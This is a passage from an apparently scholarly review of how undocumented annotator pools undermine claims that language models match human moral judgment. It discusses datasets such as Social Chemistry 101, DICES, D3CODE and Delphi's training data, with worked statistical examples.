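The Kenyan agreement figure also includes English text. Of the 5,181 Kenyan passages, 405 are entirely in Swahili, 2,695 are entirely in English and 2,081 mix the two. Maronikolakis and colleagues report agreement by country, so the paper doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on Swahili text.

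Onuoha and colleagues think the low agreement probably reflects categories that don't match distinctions the annotators share. That is plausible, but the procedure could also explain it. For a passage to count as dangerous, the speaker must have great influence over an audience with grievances and an effective way to reach it. The fact-checker who found a passage could often see who had posted it and where, but the second annotator saw only the text and would have had to guess whether it met these conditions.

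The annotators' backgrounds could matter too. The two Kenyan annotators disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups that were then in power, should count as ethnic minorities. They settled it by adding a category, "large ethnic groups", which now accounts for 45% of the group targets in the Kenyan data. They disagreed about who was being attacked, not how severe the attack was, but this still shows how much local politics entered into the labels. The data statement doesn't give either man's ethnic group or political views. With only two annotators, publishing these details could easily identify them.

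People who use a finished model are even less likely to see this information. Onuoha and colleagues recommend that when a developer's model card (a document describing a model and its tests) cites safety tests in many languages, it should state how much data there was for each language, where the data came from and how it was checked. A developer could meet that standard for a model tested on XTREMESPEECH without disclosing that two men labelled all the Kenyan passages.

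## How to find out whether an undocumented annotator pool matters

An undocumented annotator pool distorts a result only if groups judge the items differently and the mix of groups in the pool differs from that in the population the claim is about. If Nigerians and Americans were equally likely to condemn the nurse who reported her brother, it wouldn't matter how many of each labelled the item. A reader can investigate by writing to the dataset makers, using evidence from datasets that describe their annotators, or collecting new judgments, which costs the most.

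### Asking the dataset makers

Emailing a dataset's creators takes little effort and can turn up unpublished information about the annotators, as it did for Social Chemistry 101. The paper that introduced the dataset describes its workers in outline, but the public files contain no annotator demographics. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked the creators for this information for their paper *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, as an earlier team had, and received the annotators' age, gender, race, income, education and family situation, among other details.

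The analysis covered 400 rules of thumb, such as "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace." Each had 50 raters instead of the usual one, drawn from a group of 100 workers. Of those workers, 56 were women, 83 gave their race as White alone, and only 11 were 50 or older. All lived in the United States. The published breakdown doesn't include country of origin, first language or political ideology, so even a successful request left large gaps in the four fields.

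The workers had estimated how many people would probably agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ran from "under 1%" to "over 90%". In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to 11 language models. They numbered the options from 0 to 4 and measured how far each model was from each demographic group:

distance = | group's most common answer − model's answer |

They then averaged the distances over all 400 rules. Nine of the 11 models came closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to workers in their thirties. Eight came closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to workers earning under $30,000. All 11 were closest to workers who had never married and to workers without children. The models showed no pattern by gender, with six closer to women and five to men.

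Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align best with younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Half the workers rated each rule, so a typical rule would have had only five or six raters aged 50 to 69, too few for their most common answer to be stable. Never-married and childless workers were each a majority of the pool, so their most common answers were more stable, which could bring them closer to any model. Group size doesn't explain the result for age, though, because the pool had more people in their thirties than in their twenties. Ranking the groups also doesn't show how far apart they were.

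Another difficulty is that the question asked workers to estimate other people's opinions. A worker of 65 might disapprove of living with a roommate of the opposite sex and still estimate, correctly, that most people accept it. Galarnyk and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how many others shared their opinions, so the answers probably reflect the workers' own views to some extent. But two groups with opposite views could give the same estimate. Agreement among the workers was also no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032), so groups could easily differ by accident. Anyone who obtains the same records could test whether older and younger workers differed by more than chance.

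### Why platform statistics are a poor substitute

If the dataset makers don't reply, the demographics of the platform they used are not a reliable substitute. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are from the United States and India. A reader who applied this to the 100 Social Chemistry workers would expect a sizeable group from India, but all of them lived in the United States. Dataset makers filter workers by country, approval rate and test results, and each filter makes the pool less like the platform as a whole. A few people may also do most of the work, as happened with Anthropic's red-teaming data.

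Accurate figures for a dataset's whole annotator pool can still be wrong for the people who labelled a particular item. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, point out that annotators usually work on batches, and that many batches may go only to members of the majority groups. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, they found that comments with a lot of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on those labels could learn that misspelled comments are harmless. Nobody could have discovered this pattern from the platform's statistics, or even from a summary of the dataset's own pool.

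### Borrowing evidence from documented datasets

Some dataset makers have recruited large, mixed pools to find out whether groups judge differently. Their results give a rough idea of how much an undocumented pool's make-up could matter, though they can't describe that pool itself.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the smaller set, 123 people in the United States each rated the safety of all 350 conversations. The researchers tried to recruit a balance of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, then dropped 19 people for careless work. For the larger set, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations between them, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

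When everyone rates the same 350 conversations, no group can look stricter merely because it got worse ones. Aroyo and colleagues found that raters agreed more within some racial groups than within others, and concluded that some demographic traits influence safety judgments more than others.

A larger difference appeared between the crowd and Google's in-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for this kind of rating. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Knowing whether experts or crowdworkers labelled a safety dataset may therefore be more important than knowing their ages.

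*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the better guide to how annotators' country affects their ratings. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments on a five-point scale and then completed a questionnaire on moral values. The dataset has 4,554 comments, each rated by at least three people in every region.

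To see whether regions had distinct views, Davani and colleagues compared agreement inside a region with agreement across its border:

ratio = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A ratio above 1 means people in a region agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31), and lowest in the region that includes China (1.00). Six of the eight ratios differed significantly from chance, and three still did after a correction for testing many groups. But agreement was low everywhere, and North Americans agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders (0.14 versus 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

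Davani and colleagues also list comments on which regional majorities disagreed. In one, the commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions didn't. This is weak evidence of a regional difference on that comment, because a typical comment had only about four raters per region, and a majority of four people can easily flip by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 60% against 40% on a single item, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 95 people in each group.

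Disagreement in D3CODE is probably higher than it would be for ordinary text, because half the comments came from a selection that favoured disagreement and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. But the annotators all had to read and write English well, and people in Cairo or São Paulo who do paid surveys in English may be more like Americans than their neighbours are, which would make differences between countries look smaller.

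Annotators from different regions disagreed least about comments that an automatic tagger had selected for their moral sentiment. That is mildly reassuring for moral datasets, but rating whether a moralising comment is offensive is a different task from judging the conduct it describes.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of demographic traits by calculating how much of the variation among ratings of the same item each trait explains. Its data include POPQUORN, whose offensiveness section has ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments.

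| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Most that any one demographic trait explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues, DICES | 123 in the US; 173 in the US and India | 350 and 990 conversations | 1.7% |
| Davani and colleagues, D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | 4,554 comments | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness section | 262 after Maurer and colleagues cleaned the data | 1,500 comments | 2.6% |

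If all Brazilians gave a comment one rating and all Germans another, country would explain 100% of the variation in their ratings. The actual figures are far smaller. In the same analysis, two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

These percentages are averages over items, so they can hide large effects on a few items. A trait that explained 40% of the variation on one item in ten and none on the rest would average 4%. The datasets also measure offensiveness and safety, and judgments about cheating or family duty may not divide people to the same degree.

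### Re-annotating a sample

Collecting new judgments on the dataset's own items avoids that assumption. Santy and colleagues re-annotated 300 Social Chemistry items through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in online experiments to learn about themselves. Volunteers rated how acceptable each action was and in return could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. The 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings.

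For each demographic group, Santy and colleagues averaged the group's ratings of each item and correlated those averages with the original labels (Pearson's r). A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages rose and fell exactly in line with the labels. The table shows some of the results, with country groups based on where people had lived longest.

| Group | Ratings | Correlation with the labels |
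|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 |
| Native speakers of other languages | 2,157 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 30 | 4,066 | 0.74 |
| Aged 40 to 50 | 655 | 0.62 |
| Aged 50 to 60 | 308 | 0.69 |

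Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset aligns best with people who are Western, White, young and college-educated. They note that these people resemble the original annotators, who were mostly White American women in their thirties with a college education. But the dataset correlated less with volunteers in their thirties (0.66) than with those in their twenties. Their published results have no breakdown by political ideology.

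The unequal group sizes make the table hard to read. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per item, and Latin America fewer than one. An average of 28 ratings is steady, but a single rating is full of personal quirks, which lower its correlation with anything. A standard formula estimates how reliable an average of k ratings is:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Here α is the reliability of one rating, for which Krippendorff's alpha for the English-speaking group, 0.51, is a reasonable stand-in. With 28 ratings, the reliability is 0.97. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so if Santy and colleagues had collected only one rating per item from English-speaking countries, the expected correlation would have been about 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97), or 0.55. African and Islamic countries scored 0.54. Most of the apparent gap between volunteers from those countries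 and the labels could therefore come from having few ratings per item rather than from different morals. Latin America is somewhat below this estimate and the Baltic countries are well above it, but with so few ratings neither figure means much.

The gap for language is better supported. Native speakers of other languages gave about seven ratings per item. The same calculation predicts a correlation of roughly 0.7 for that many ratings, but their actual correlation was 0.62. Some of that gap may reflect trouble with English idioms, and some may reflect country rather than language, since most of these people presumably grew up outside English-speaking countries. Age shows no clear trend once group sizes are taken into account.

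Correlation can also miss a difference between groups. If Brazilians rated every action one point less acceptable than Americans did, the two groups would have identical correlations with the labels, although they would disagree about many actions near the middle of the scale. Comparing average ratings would reveal this difference. For "Telling a woman what to do", for example, women averaged −1.33, which counts as "it's bad", and men averaged −0.38, which counts as "it's okay".

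Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers needed internet access and that people who choose to take part in such studies may differ from those who don't. Someone in Lima who enjoys comparing herself with an AI system in English is unlikely to be a typical Peruvian. The researchers also picked items partly for being controversial, so the volunteers probably disagreed more than they would have about the dataset as a whole.

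A team with a fixed budget has to choose between having more items rated and having more people rate each item. Three thousand ratings could cover 300 items with five people from each of two countries, or 30 items with 50 from each. The first design gives a better estimate of how far the countries differ overall, while the second lets the team identify which labels would change. Either would compare the two countries more fairly than a volunteer sample in which one group supplied over 70% of the ratings.

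### How much demographics explain

Some researchers doubt that demographics deserve this much attention. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For instance, older annotators might rate profanity more harshly on average, while many 70-year-olds don't mind it.

They tested this with 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people in the United States. Their baseline model learned each annotator's habits from that person's earlier ratings. They then added a component for the annotator's group, such as an age band, and as a control repeated the experiment with people assigned to groups at random. For women, the model's F1 score was 62.2 at baseline, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation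 was statistically significant.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics add anything to a record of how each person tended to rate. Their baseline model already included that record, and with it any effect of age on those rating habits. A reader who has only aggregated labels has no such record. The study also didn't examine aggregated labels, and it tested only age, one of the four fields.

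Later work is divided. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026) reports the opposite conclusion from the same toxicity dataset. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds no relevant associations with annotators' backgrounds, but notes that effects seem strongest when content is about the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, education and political leaning together explained only a limited part of the variation among annotators.

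Annotator demographics can account for a small share of the variation in labels even when groups label very differently. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses labels for sexism and finds that differences between tweets account for 92% of the variation, while demographics and random error share the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. If a White annotator had a 20% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator's chance would be about 58%. The 92% mostly reflects the difference between plainly sexist tweets and plainly harmless ones, so it is a poor measure of how much groups disagree about the tweets in between. Age and gender had no significant effect.

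Maurer and colleagues ran one of the more careful analyses, covering four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model accounted for some annotators being harsher than others and some comments being worse. In POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of traits did. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns and show almost no effect.

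Ideology can also raise annotators' ratings on some items and lower them on others. Maurer and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but comments in African American English as more toxic. Because such differences can offset each other, conservatives' average ratings over a whole dataset might look no different from anyone else's.

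### Moral values and attitudes

People's beliefs may predict their labels better than their age or address does. Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two random halves. The only trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was "care", the moral importance a person attaches to protecting others from harm. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people marked which of 19 values, such as achievement or security, a social media post expressed. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, including humility and hedonism.

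Other evidence that annotators' attitudes matter is nearly circular. In the dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used, Maurer and colleagues found that the traits with the most consistent effects were whether a person thought a comment was fine to see and whether they wanted it removed. Someone who wants a comment removed will naturally rate it as toxic, so answering these questions is close to labeling the comment again. The answers don't describe the annotator in a way that would carry over to other comments.

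Davani and colleagues compared values with geography more directly by sorting their annotators into six clusters by moral values. One cluster had the highest ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders of any group, at 1.46, but another had the lowest, at 0.75. Regions were more consistently distinct than these clusters. Moral values are therefore worth collecting alongside country, but D3CODE doesn't support replacing one with the other.

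### How a weak predictor can change a label

Predicting one person's answer is much harder than predicting a pool's average, and a benchmark's labels depend on the pool. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% of people in country B think the nurse was wrong to report her brother. In a pool split evenly between the countries, country explains only 4% of the variation in answers:

share explained = 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04

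The 0.1 is the distance between each country's average and the overall average of 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the total variance of an evenly split yes-or-no answer. Guessing each annotator's answer from their country would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By the standards of the sceptical studies, country hardly matters here.

Now compare two lopsided pools.

| | 90% from A, 10% from B | 10% from A, 90% from B |
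|---|---|---|
| Expected share who answer "wrong" | 58% | 42% |
| Chance that the label is "wrong" with 5 annotators | 65% | 35% |
| Chance that the label is "wrong" with 101 annotators | 95% | 5% |

The chances come from treating each annotator as an independent draw from the pool. Adding annotators strengthens the effect of country, because it averages out differences between individuals but not the difference between the countries. If a benchmark had 1,000 items like this one and five annotators for each, a model that always answered "wrong" would score about 65% against labels from the pool dominated by A and 35% against labels from the other pool.

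Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the general version of this argument. When a model predicts the average of n people's answers, its expected squared error has two parts:

expected error = error the model could reduce + σ² / n

The second part comes from individual differences that demographics can't explain, and it shrinks as n grows. They checked this by prompting nine language models to predict offensiveness ratings, with and without the annotators' demographics. When the models predicted individual ratings, adding demographics and some reasoning about them raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 58.8%. When they predicted the average rating from everyone who rated an item, the squared error fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of that improvement may have little to do with knowledge of particular groups, because models without the demographics too often predicted that nearly everyone would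 agree, and simulating varied people corrected this.

The nurse example depends on opinion being close to evenly divided. If 90% of people in A and 70% in B answered "wrong", country would explain slightly more of the variation (about 6%), but a large pool would produce the label "wrong" whatever its mix. The possible shift is easy to calculate:

change in the pool's average = change in A's share of the pool × gap between A and B

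If two groups of annotators, A and B, differ by 20 points, changing the pool from 10% A to 90% A shifts the average by 16 points. In a large vote, an 85 to 15 majority would remain after that shift, but a 55 to 45 majority might not. When a dataset's files include vote counts, a reader can count the close votes before emailing anyone, then spend any re-annotation budget on those items.

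## Which claims about matching human morality cannot be checked

The annotator information a reader needs depends on the claim. Someone who says a model matches moral judgment across cultures has to show which countries the judgments came from, and someone who says it does so across generations has to show the annotators' ages.

| Claim | What a reader needs to check it | What a reader can say without it |
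|---|---|---|
| "Agrees with humans" | A description of the pool: country, language, age and ideology | The model matched this dataset's labels a certain share of the time |
| "Matches moral judgment across cultures" | Country and language, with results for each group | The model's answers change when a prompt names a country |
| "Is politically balanced" | Ideology, with results for each group | The model treats political groups alike when a prompt names them |
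| "Holds across generations" | Age, with results for each group | The model matched the pool as a whole |
| "Beats the human baseline" | A description of the people who set the labels and of the people the model beat | The model did better than these particular people on this test |

A summary of the annotator pool is enough to check the first claim. To check claims about cultures, politics and generations, the reader also needs a separate result for each group, which other researchers can calculate only from annotator-level records.

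### "Agrees with humans"

Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and York University trained Delphi, a language model, to judge everyday situations. Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million judgments, about 87% of them derived from Social Chemistry 101.

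The revised text of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. Discover Magazine's headline, *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, makes this sound like a finding about people in general. The later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 92.8% but describes it as a match with crowdworkers' labels. It also reports that Delphi predicts the judgments of "US participants" and that the training judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

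A reader can partly check this narrower claim. An appendix to the earlier paper gives the age and race of the workers behind Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and a collection of offensive posts. It lists "N/A" for SCRUPLES and for ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios, though these two supply only about 3% of the Norm Bank. It does not give the workers' political ideology for any of the five datasets.

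The people behind the 92.8% are harder to identify. The figure equals the average of two scores from a separate evaluation, in which three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible. The majority accepted 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3% of its answers to yes-or-no statements. The appendix describes the people who made the source datasets but not these workers.

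An evaluator can also find "it's rude" plausible without having chosen it. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's free-form judgments with stored labels in three categories (good, bad and up to the individual) and found an accuracy of 80.4%. Merging "good" with "up to the individual" raised accuracy to 93.5%. Always choosing the more common of the two remaining labels would have scored 66.1%.

The majority vote doesn't show what share of the individual votes favoured Delphi's answers. The share would be 62% (0.928 × 2/3) if every accepted answer won by two votes to one and every rejected answer lost by three to none. It would be 95% if every accepted answer was unanimous and every rejected one got one vote. Without the individual votes or a description of the voters, the most that can safely be said is that about 93% of Delphi's answers were each accepted by at least two of three Mechanical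 Turk workers.

### From an overall score to a group

Suppose a model agrees with 95% of the judgments made by people in group A and 70% of those made by people in group B. If A supplied 80% of the judgments, the model's overall agreement is 90%:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

In a population split evenly between the groups, the same model would agree with 82.5% of judgments:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

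The model hasn't changed, and neither has anyone's opinion. A reader who knows the result for each group can recalculate the score for any mix of the two. A reader who has only the 90% can still work out limits on how often the model agrees with a group, provided the group's share of the judgments is known. Call the overall agreement a, the group's share s, agreement with the group g, and agreement with everyone else h:

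a = s × g + (1 − s) × h

g = (a − (1 − s) × h) / s

Agreement with the group is lowest if the model agrees with everyone else all the time (h = 1) and highest if it never does (h = 0). Since no agreement rate can be below 0 or above 1, the limits are:

max(0, (a − (1 − s)) / s) ≤ g ≤ min(1, a / s)

For an overall agreement of 90%, they work out as follows.

| Group's share of the judgments | Lowest possible agreement with the group | Highest possible agreement |
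|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |

A group with a 10% share could account for all of the model's disagreements. If nobody has published the group's share, it could be 10% or less, so the overall score doesn't show how often the model agrees with the group.

Real annotator pools often include groups this small. Of the 100 Social Chemistry workers whose demographics Galarnyk and colleagues obtained, 11 were 50 or older. If each worker had made the same number of judgments and a model agreed with 90% of all the judgments, it could still agree with only 9% of those made by the older workers.

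An agreement of 9% is very unlikely, because people of different ages share most of their moral views. A reader with some evidence about how far groups differ can narrow the range. If the model agrees with everyone else d more often than with the group, then:

g = a − (1 − s) × d

If the group's share is 10% and the gap is at most 10 percentage points, agreement with the group is at least 81%. That estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for the gap, which has to come from a dataset whose maker recorded the annotators' backgrounds.

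These limits apply to individual judgments, not to majority labels, which can omit a minority's dissent entirely. If the same two of every five annotators are always outvoted, a model can match every label without ever agreeing with those two. Calculating the limits also requires the group's share of judgments, which can differ greatly from its share of annotators if a few people did most of the work.

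### "Holds across generations"

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings from five published papers. They first showed the model 16 rated scenarios from one of the papers, by Mickelberg and colleagues. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

The Mickelberg data included participants' age and gender, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every age group and for each gender. The age comparison checks whether the result holds across generations. It was possible only because the data included ages, and it covers just one of the five sources. Dillion and colleagues also warn that most language models fail to capture the views of Americans over 65.

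A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not how often they match. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which is easy to misread as agreement 95% of the time. If people rated scenarios from −4 to 4 and a model always gave half their rating, the correlation would be 1, although the two would agree only on scenarios rated 0.

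The choice of scenarios also raises the correlation. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the actions ranged from mild ones, such as yelling at a server, to severe ones, such as harming another person. Nearly everyone ranks these the same way. Suppose the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the model's errors, unrelated to those ratings, have one of 0.8:

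correlation = 2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²) = 0.95

If the scenarios were more alike, so that the human ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.8, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.71. A correlation above 0.93 for every age group could therefore reflect little more than agreement between young and old people that violence is worse than rudeness.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study led by Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work supplied some of the 464 scenarios. His team compared ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

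Comparing averages also misses variation among people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, used GPT-3.5 to rerun 14 psychology studies. They could analyse only eight, and the original result held up in three. They couldn't analyse the other six because the model's answers varied little or not at all between runs, even on questions about politics and moral philosophy. They call this the "correct answer" effect. Such a model may come close to the average of an evenly divided group without representing either side.

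Dillion and colleagues call their result "just one anecdote" and advise against strong claims about how humanlike the models are. They add that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce varied opinions to the most common one. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reply that moral psychology can't do without human subjects. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since Dillion and colleagues also expect models to supplement human participants rather than fully replace them.

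### "Matches moral judgment across cultures"

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects 21st-century American morals, but add that it shows some awareness of other cultures. For example, it labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. They also report that it fails in some cases, labeling the same greeting "okay" in Qatar and eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people consider it unclean.

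These examples show that naming a country can change Delphi's answer, sometimes in a sensible direction, but not how often Delphi agrees with people in Vietnam or India. To measure that, researchers would need to collect judgments on many more situations from people who live there, and record each annotator's country and language. Country alone isn't enough because people who take a survey in English may not be typical of their country.

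Models can look worse when researchers do know where people live. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that compared models' estimates of moral values with the values of people in different societies. The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. A single average across countries could have hidden this, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

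### "Is politically balanced"

A model could be called politically balanced if it agrees equally often with people on the left and the right. Testing this requires judgments from people whose politics were recorded, with enough on each side to measure agreement separately.

Researchers need the same information to show that a model is unbalanced. Dillion and colleagues cite research in which GPT models overrepresented the views of liberal, wealthier and highly educated people, while some models not trained on human feedback were closer to moderates. But their own subgroup results cover age and gender, not politics, so the correlation of 0.95 can't show whether GPT-3.5 was closer to liberals or conservatives on the 464 scenarios.

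Asking annotators to guess what the other side thinks is a poor substitute for asking that side directly. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the cross-cultural study, told the psychology news site PsyPost that liberals and conservatives often misjudge each other's moral values.

Researchers can test one kind of political balance without knowing any annotator's politics. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and inserted 213 identities into them, including Democrats, Republicans, libertarians, liberals and conservatives. Delphi's answers conflicted with the declaration on two of the 190 statements about these five political groups, an error rate of 1.05%. Delphi therefore almost always granted these groups the same rights, but it could still give the liberal answer to every disputed question about abortion or taxes.

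### "Beats the human baseline"

A claim that a model beats humans involves two groups, the people who set the standard and the people the model outperformed. If the groups differ, the comparison may reflect who they were rather than how well anyone reasons.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate explanations of why various actions were right or wrong. The participants didn't know that GPT-4 had written some of the explanations. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* reports that people tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous and trustworthy.

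The raters represented US adults, but *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates and that the test used ten pairs of answers. The reply attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style. The study shows that US adults preferred GPT-4's answers to those of some undergraduates. It does not show how GPT-4 would compare with experienced counsellors or with people of the raters' own ages.

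Using the same people for both roles avoids that mismatch but creates another problem. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested whether language models could detect moral themes such as care, loyalty and authority in more than 100,000 texts labelled by nearly 700 people. The researchers conclude that the models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators.

Their method is Bayesian, which here means that it estimates the probability of each label from everyone's answers and from how reliable each annotator seems:

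probability of a label ∝ how common the label is × the chance of each annotator's answer if the label is right

Suppose half of all texts appeal to loyalty. Two annotators who are right 80% of the time find such an appeal in a tweet, and a third, who is right 60% of the time, doesn't. The odds that the tweet appeals to loyalty are:

(0.8 / 0.2)² × (0.4 / 0.6) = 10.7 to 1

This gives a probability of 91%. Unlike a majority vote, the method keeps some of the uncertainty. But it estimates reliability by comparing annotators with one another, so someone who consistently reads texts differently from the rest will look inaccurate. If 80% of the annotators come from A and people from B read three texts in ten differently, a careful annotator from B might score about 70%. A model that imitates A would then appear more accurate than everyone from B.

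Skorski and Landowska's method can allow for such differences by including annotators' backgrounds, but they left backgrounds out because little demographic information was available, and only one of their three collections had more. They acknowledge that this limits their ability to account for known sources of variation, and that English-language data brings a cultural bias. Their results therefore support the claim that the models came closer to the estimated consensus than most of these annotators did, but not the claim that models detect morality better than humans in general.

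The percentiles can also sound more impressive than they are. Six trained coders labelled the Reddit comments, so a model that came first on that collection ranked above only those six people.

One Reddit comment asks whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator found any moral language in it, but the model Claude Sonnet 4 found appeals to care, fairness and authority. Skorski and Landowska count this as something the humans missed, and an independent expert who reviewed a selection of such cases sided with the models in most of them. The annotators may have missed it, but a reader in Algiers might also see more in the comment than a coder elsewhere would, and nobody can test this without knowing where the coders were from.

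### A claim that stays within its annotator pool

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller pool and was more careful about what it represents. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each of 500 items chosen from ETHICS. The paper states that all five share a broadly Central European background, and that readers shouldn't treat the study as culturally representative or the majority label as universal moral truth.

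This is a loose summary of the pool under the five-level scheme. It leaves out the annotators' countries, ages and political views. Readers still know roughly whose judgments the labels contain. *Beyond Human Judgment* has well over a hundred times as many annotators, but readers can't tell even roughly who most of them were.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. It would be easy to conclude that the models were as good as the humans, but the figures measure different things. The first compares a model with a majority, and the second compares one person with another. If every item had three labels and two possible answers, an agreement of 88.1% means that about 18% of items split two to one:

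1 − 0.881 = 2/3 × share of split items

One annotator in three is outvoted on a split item, so the average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time, more often than any of the three models. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority.

Some disagreements could be cultural. In one item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All the annotators who judged it thought this was a reasonable expectation, while the three leading models did not. Perhaps people in Central Europe expect a satisfied customer to recommend a seller, or perhaps many people in Texas would agree with these annotators too. Machidon and colleagues don't claim to know whether the difference is cultural, and their data can't show it.

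### Items that nearly everyone agrees on

Annotator demographics may seem unnecessary for items on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. Jiang and colleagues cite research that found philosophical intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and they say the ETHICS scenarios were chosen to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

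The objection holds when people from different groups have actually judged the items and agreed. If 98% of people in A and 96% in B accept a label, overall support for it stays between 96% and 98% whatever the mix of the two groups. A unanimous vote in a pool known to be varied is also good evidence. But in an undocumented pool, annotators may agree only because they are similar. For example, if they all live in Ohio, an item they find uncontroversial might still divide people in Lahore.

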